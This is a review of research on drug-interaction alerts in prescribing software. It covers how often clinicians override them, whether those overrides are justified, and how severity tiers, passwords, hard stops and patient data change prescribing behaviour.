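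The typical clinician may accept almost no drug-interaction alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* followed 112 clinicians who received a median of 966 interaction and allergy alerts a year. Three quarters of them accepted no more than 0.3% of their alerts.

### When an override is right

An override is correct if the alert doesn't apply to the patient or if the clinician has already dealt with the risk. In Leuven, half of the "very severe" alerts concerned two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots). The software raised an alert whenever a doctor prescribed both within seven days of each other, even if one replaced the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found only 88 in which the patient was due to take both drugs.

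Nearly a third of the Leuven alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, which doctors measure on a heart tracing. The software didn't use the tracing. Doctors often overrode these alerts because the patient's QT interval was normal or they were already monitoring it.

Alerts in primary care show a similar pattern. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, two specialist physicians reviewed 405 alerts from Swedish patients' medication lists and agreed that 35 of them (9%) required action before the next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned interactions that the patients' doctors had already dealt with.

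Three of the studies in the first table also judged whether overrides were justified:

| Overrides reviewed | Number | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, prescribers with the highest override rates | 496 | 68.2% |
| US academic center, highest severity | 193 | 0.5% |
| US academic center, other high-priority alerts | 371 | 68.7% |
| Leuven, "very severe" | 14,320 | 96.8% needed no action from the pharmacist |

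The gap between 0.5% and 96.8% probably reflects differences in the alerts and in how reviewers judged them more than differences in how careful the doctors were. Edrees and colleagues applied preset criteria, and their highest-severity group consisted of drug pairs that prescribers had previously been unable to order together. The Leuven pharmacists judged whether anyone needed to act on the particular patient's case immediately. Severity ratings also differ between reference sources, so "highest severity" covers different drug pairs in different hospitals.

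Edrees and colleagues report that 45.4% of overrides were appropriate, but they oversampled highest-severity overrides, which made up a third of the sample and only about 1% of all overrides at the center. Weighting highest-severity and other overrides by how common they were at the center gives roughly 68% appropriate.

The Boston figure has a different weakness. Reviewers first screened the overrides by drug pair and opened the patient's chart only if the pair passed. An override could therefore fail even if the notes gave a good reason for the unusual combination.

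Edrees and colleagues found that, among patients at the US center who received the drug, an adverse drug event followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Reviewers still found no event after more than nine in ten of the inappropriate overrides, which helps explain why doctors learn from experience to click past alerts.

### Promises to monitor the patient

The Boston software made prescribers choose a reason before they could override a Level 2 alert. The most common choice was "Will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 such overrides that had passed the first screening, and found that only 43 prescribers (35.5%) had ordered the test in time.

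For warfarin, "in time" meant an INR test within three weeks. In the study that Vega and colleagues describe, bleeding risk peaked 6 to 10 days after the antibiotic, so a doctor could meet this standard by testing after the most dangerous days.

In Medina, doctors made the same promise to monitor in a third of the overrides, but nobody checked whether they kept it. Alanazi and colleagues interpret the stated reasons as a sign that the doctors were ready to deal with the consequences. The Boston charts are a reason to doubt this interpretation.

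Some override reasons suggest that prescribers had not read the alert closely. Paterno found 27 overrides in which the prescriber chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" for the painkiller tramadol with the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, but when Paterno reproduced that alert, it contained no recommended dose. At Hokkaido, nearly every doctor chose "others". Hospitals also use different lists of reasons. Wright, McEvoy and Aaron (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 distinct reasons across 10 US sites. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors reject an alert will probably learn more from a sample of charts than from the menu choices.

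### Severity tiers

The Boston hospital group once ran the same interaction rules in two ways. At one hospital, every alert interrupted the prescriber, who could override any of them. The other sorted alerts into three tiers:

- **Level 1:** the prescriber must cancel one of the drugs.
- **Level 2:** the prescriber can continue after giving a reason.
- **Level 3:** the information appears on the screen without interrupting.

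Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts from the two hospitals.

| Share of alerts accepted | Without tiers | With tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 34% | 100% |
| Moderately severe | 10% | 29% |
| All | 10% | 29% |

The software left the prescriber no other choice, so the 100% doesn't show that the label persuaded anyone. The row for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because doctors at both hospitals could override those. Tiering may have helped there by marking the alerts as more serious, or by removing interruptions for minor ones, which made up 77% of the alerts in the group's outpatient clinics. Nobody assigned the doctors to the two hospitals at random, so differences between the doctors may explain the result instead.

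Prescribers at the hospital without tiered alerts still accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They must have judged the danger from the drug names or the message, since all alerts looked alike.

### The label and the interruption

A severity label seems to have a small effect when the prescriber can override the alert. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, Isaac, Weissman and colleagues (2009) studied clinicians in three US states who used the same prescribing system. The clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low ones. Part of that difference must come from the drugs themselves, so the label's own effect is even smaller.

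High-severity interactions accounted for 61.6% of those alerts, so the high-severity label can't have done much to single out the important ones. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an Australian hospital pharmacist complained that if every alert is labelled "Major", the word starts to seem less important.

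Acceptance also varies widely among alerts with the same label and the same interruption. These are four of the Level 2 pairs in Paterno's outpatient study:

| Drug pair | Alerts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sumatriptan and zolmitriptan (both for migraine) | 65 | 91% |
| Tramadol and cyclobenzaprine | 289 | 63% |
| Warfarin and double-strength trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 208 | 45% |
| Tacrolimus (prevents transplant rejection) and voriconazole (antifungal) | 64 | 28% |

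A doctor can easily drop one of two similar migraine drugs, but a transplant patient with a fungal infection may need both tacrolimus and voriconazole, with blood tests to adjust the dose. Whether the patient has a good alternative probably explains more of this variation than anything on the alert.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, compared two alerts shown when clinicians ordered warfarin with an NSAID painkiller. One was a commercial passive alert, and the other required a response but let clinicians answer "continue". Clinicians gave up the order after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of those requiring a response, so the requirement made no measurable difference.

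### Passwords

Hokkaido University Hospital made its alerts much harder to override. A doctor who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed every day, and then enter a reason. Doctors still prescribed the pair in 111 of the 170 cases (65.3%).

The doctors who overrode the alert can't have clicked past it by accident. Nasuhara and colleagues describe some who thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. The most common override was for a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, and doctors may well have decided that the benefit was worth the risk.

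The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the password reduced dangerous prescribing. The researchers found no interaction-related incidents among the patients whose doctors overrode an alert. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no incidents in 111 cases.

Doctors in Leuven also had to type a reason and confirm it with a password, though they didn't need to call anyone. They overrode 88.2% of the alerts. Extra steps add to doctors' work, and they do little good when most alerts are wrong for the patient.

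### A near-absolute stop for warfarin and the antibiotic

The strongest evidence on changing prescribers' behavior comes from a trial of the warfarin warning. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how their team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups.

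For one group of clinicians, the software blocked any order that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert labeled the combination "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. The other group got no such alert, and pharmacists phoned them about the bleeding risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

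| | Near-absolute stop | Phone call from a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (or orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

This effect is far larger than any label or response box has produced, even though the alert gave no mechanism and cited no source. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a clinician who changed the order an hour later, after the pharmacist's call, would not count in the right-hand column. The stop also became steadily less effective after its first three months, although a difference between the groups remained.

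The researchers checked for unintended harm every month and found four cases. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's review board stopped the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

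The stop delayed or prevented needed treatment in four of the 52 patients in that group who had set off an alert, or about one in 13. The trial's main measure could not detect this because it counted a success whenever a clinician gave up the order, even if the patient needed the drug. The stop made clinicians follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Strom and Schinnar conclude that they can't tell whether the block's benefits outweighed its harms, because nobody reviewed how many patients who took both drugs bled. A block is easiest to defend for drugs that no patient should take together. Warfarin and this antibiotic are poor candidates for one, because some patients need both and doctors can manage the risk.

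### How often clinicians open the evidence

Many alerts show the mechanism and references only when the clinician clicks a button. In Leuven, the button opens information on the drugs' effects, the mechanism, management options, risk factors and literature. When Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed the hospital's doctors, 27 of 173 (15.6%) remembered opening this information in the past three months, and 131 said they had not. Almost half had changed a prescription because of an alert in the same period, so many of them must have acted on the short message alone.

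Only about one in ten of the invited doctors responded. If they were more interested in the software than their colleagues, the true figure is even lower.

Young Swedish doctors described their habits more favorably. In *Pharmacotherapeutic actions related to drug interaction alerts*, Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2024) asked hospital interns and trainee family doctors how often they click for details. Of the 95 who answered, 59% usually did so when the alert advised avoiding the combination, and 31% when the interaction was manageable. The severity label may therefore influence doctors partly by helping them decide which explanations to read.

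The doctors also used the evidence grade to decide whether to open an alert's details. Of those who answered, 43% opened them only when the interaction was supported by studies in humans, while 21% also opened them when the evidence was weaker. This saves time, but it means doctors rarely read the evidence when it is weak, which is when reading it would most often justify overriding the alert.

These figures are self-reported by doctors, and logs would be more reliable. Some systems already record the clicks. Jalali, Johannesson and colleagues (2021), in *dfgcompare*, used logs from the Stockholm region to compare how caregivers prescribed when they did and didn't look into an interaction. *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, a randomized trial in which the software did not improve care, logged each request for more details about a reminder. Hospitals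 that follow the FDA's advice to link alerts to their sources could count the clicks easily, and relate them to whether the override was justified.

### Adding the patient's data

Clinicians often ask for alerts that take account of the patient. Biady and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and pharmacists, who wanted alerts to show the patient's medication history, other illnesses and test results. One pharmacist also wanted to know whether a "major" interaction harms one patient in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

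*Adherence to drug-drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients* (Duke, Li and Dexter, 2013) reports a randomized trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians. The trial covered drug pairs that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Half of the physicians saw ordinary alerts, and the others saw alerts that also displayed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

| Alerts followed | Ordinary alert | With the patient's results |
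|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Other patients | 18.6% | 14.6% |

Seeing the potassium results led physicians to override more alerts for patients at lower risk, which could be sensible when the level was normal, but it did not make them more cautious with the patients in most danger. Adding "No INR result in the past 7 days" to the warfarin card may therefore not be enough to make a doctor order the test, though doctors might respond differently to a missing result than to an abnormal one.

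Software can also use the patient's data to decide whether to show an alert. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Muylle and colleagues in which such a system removed 92.8% of potassium alerts. In Leuven, checking whether the two anticoagulants overlapped could have removed nearly half of the "very severe" alerts. Hiding alerts prevents doctors from misreading them, but the hospital then has to make sure that the hidden alerts were unnecessary.

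### What predicts success across trials

Reviews of decision-support trials cover reminders, dosing tools and other systems as well as interaction alerts. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto et al., 2005) compared the features of systems in 70 trials. Systems did better if they gave advice automatically during normal work, gave it when and where the clinician made the decision, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, and used a computer to produce the advice. Supplying the system's reasoning or research evidence did not independently predict success.

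That is weak evidence against explanations, because systems that give reasons also differ from other systems in many other ways. A review of this kind can't isolate the effect of the explanation the way a trial of one system with and without it could.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov et al., 2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials. Systems that required clinicians to give a reason for rejecting advice had about 11 times the odds of success. This estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 64, and it fits poorly with Leuven, where doctors typed a reason and overrode the alert anyway. Systems also did better when they advised patients as well as clinicians. They did better when their own developers ran the trial, too, which may reflect better support or bias. Advice inside electronic charts or ordering systems, where interaction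 alerts appear, did worse than advice delivered in other ways.

Kwan and colleagues (2020) found in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* that decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points across 122 trials. The most successful quarter of trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had previously received the recommended care, but these factors did not account for the wide variation among trials. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results such as blood pressure targets, the median gain was only 0.3 points.
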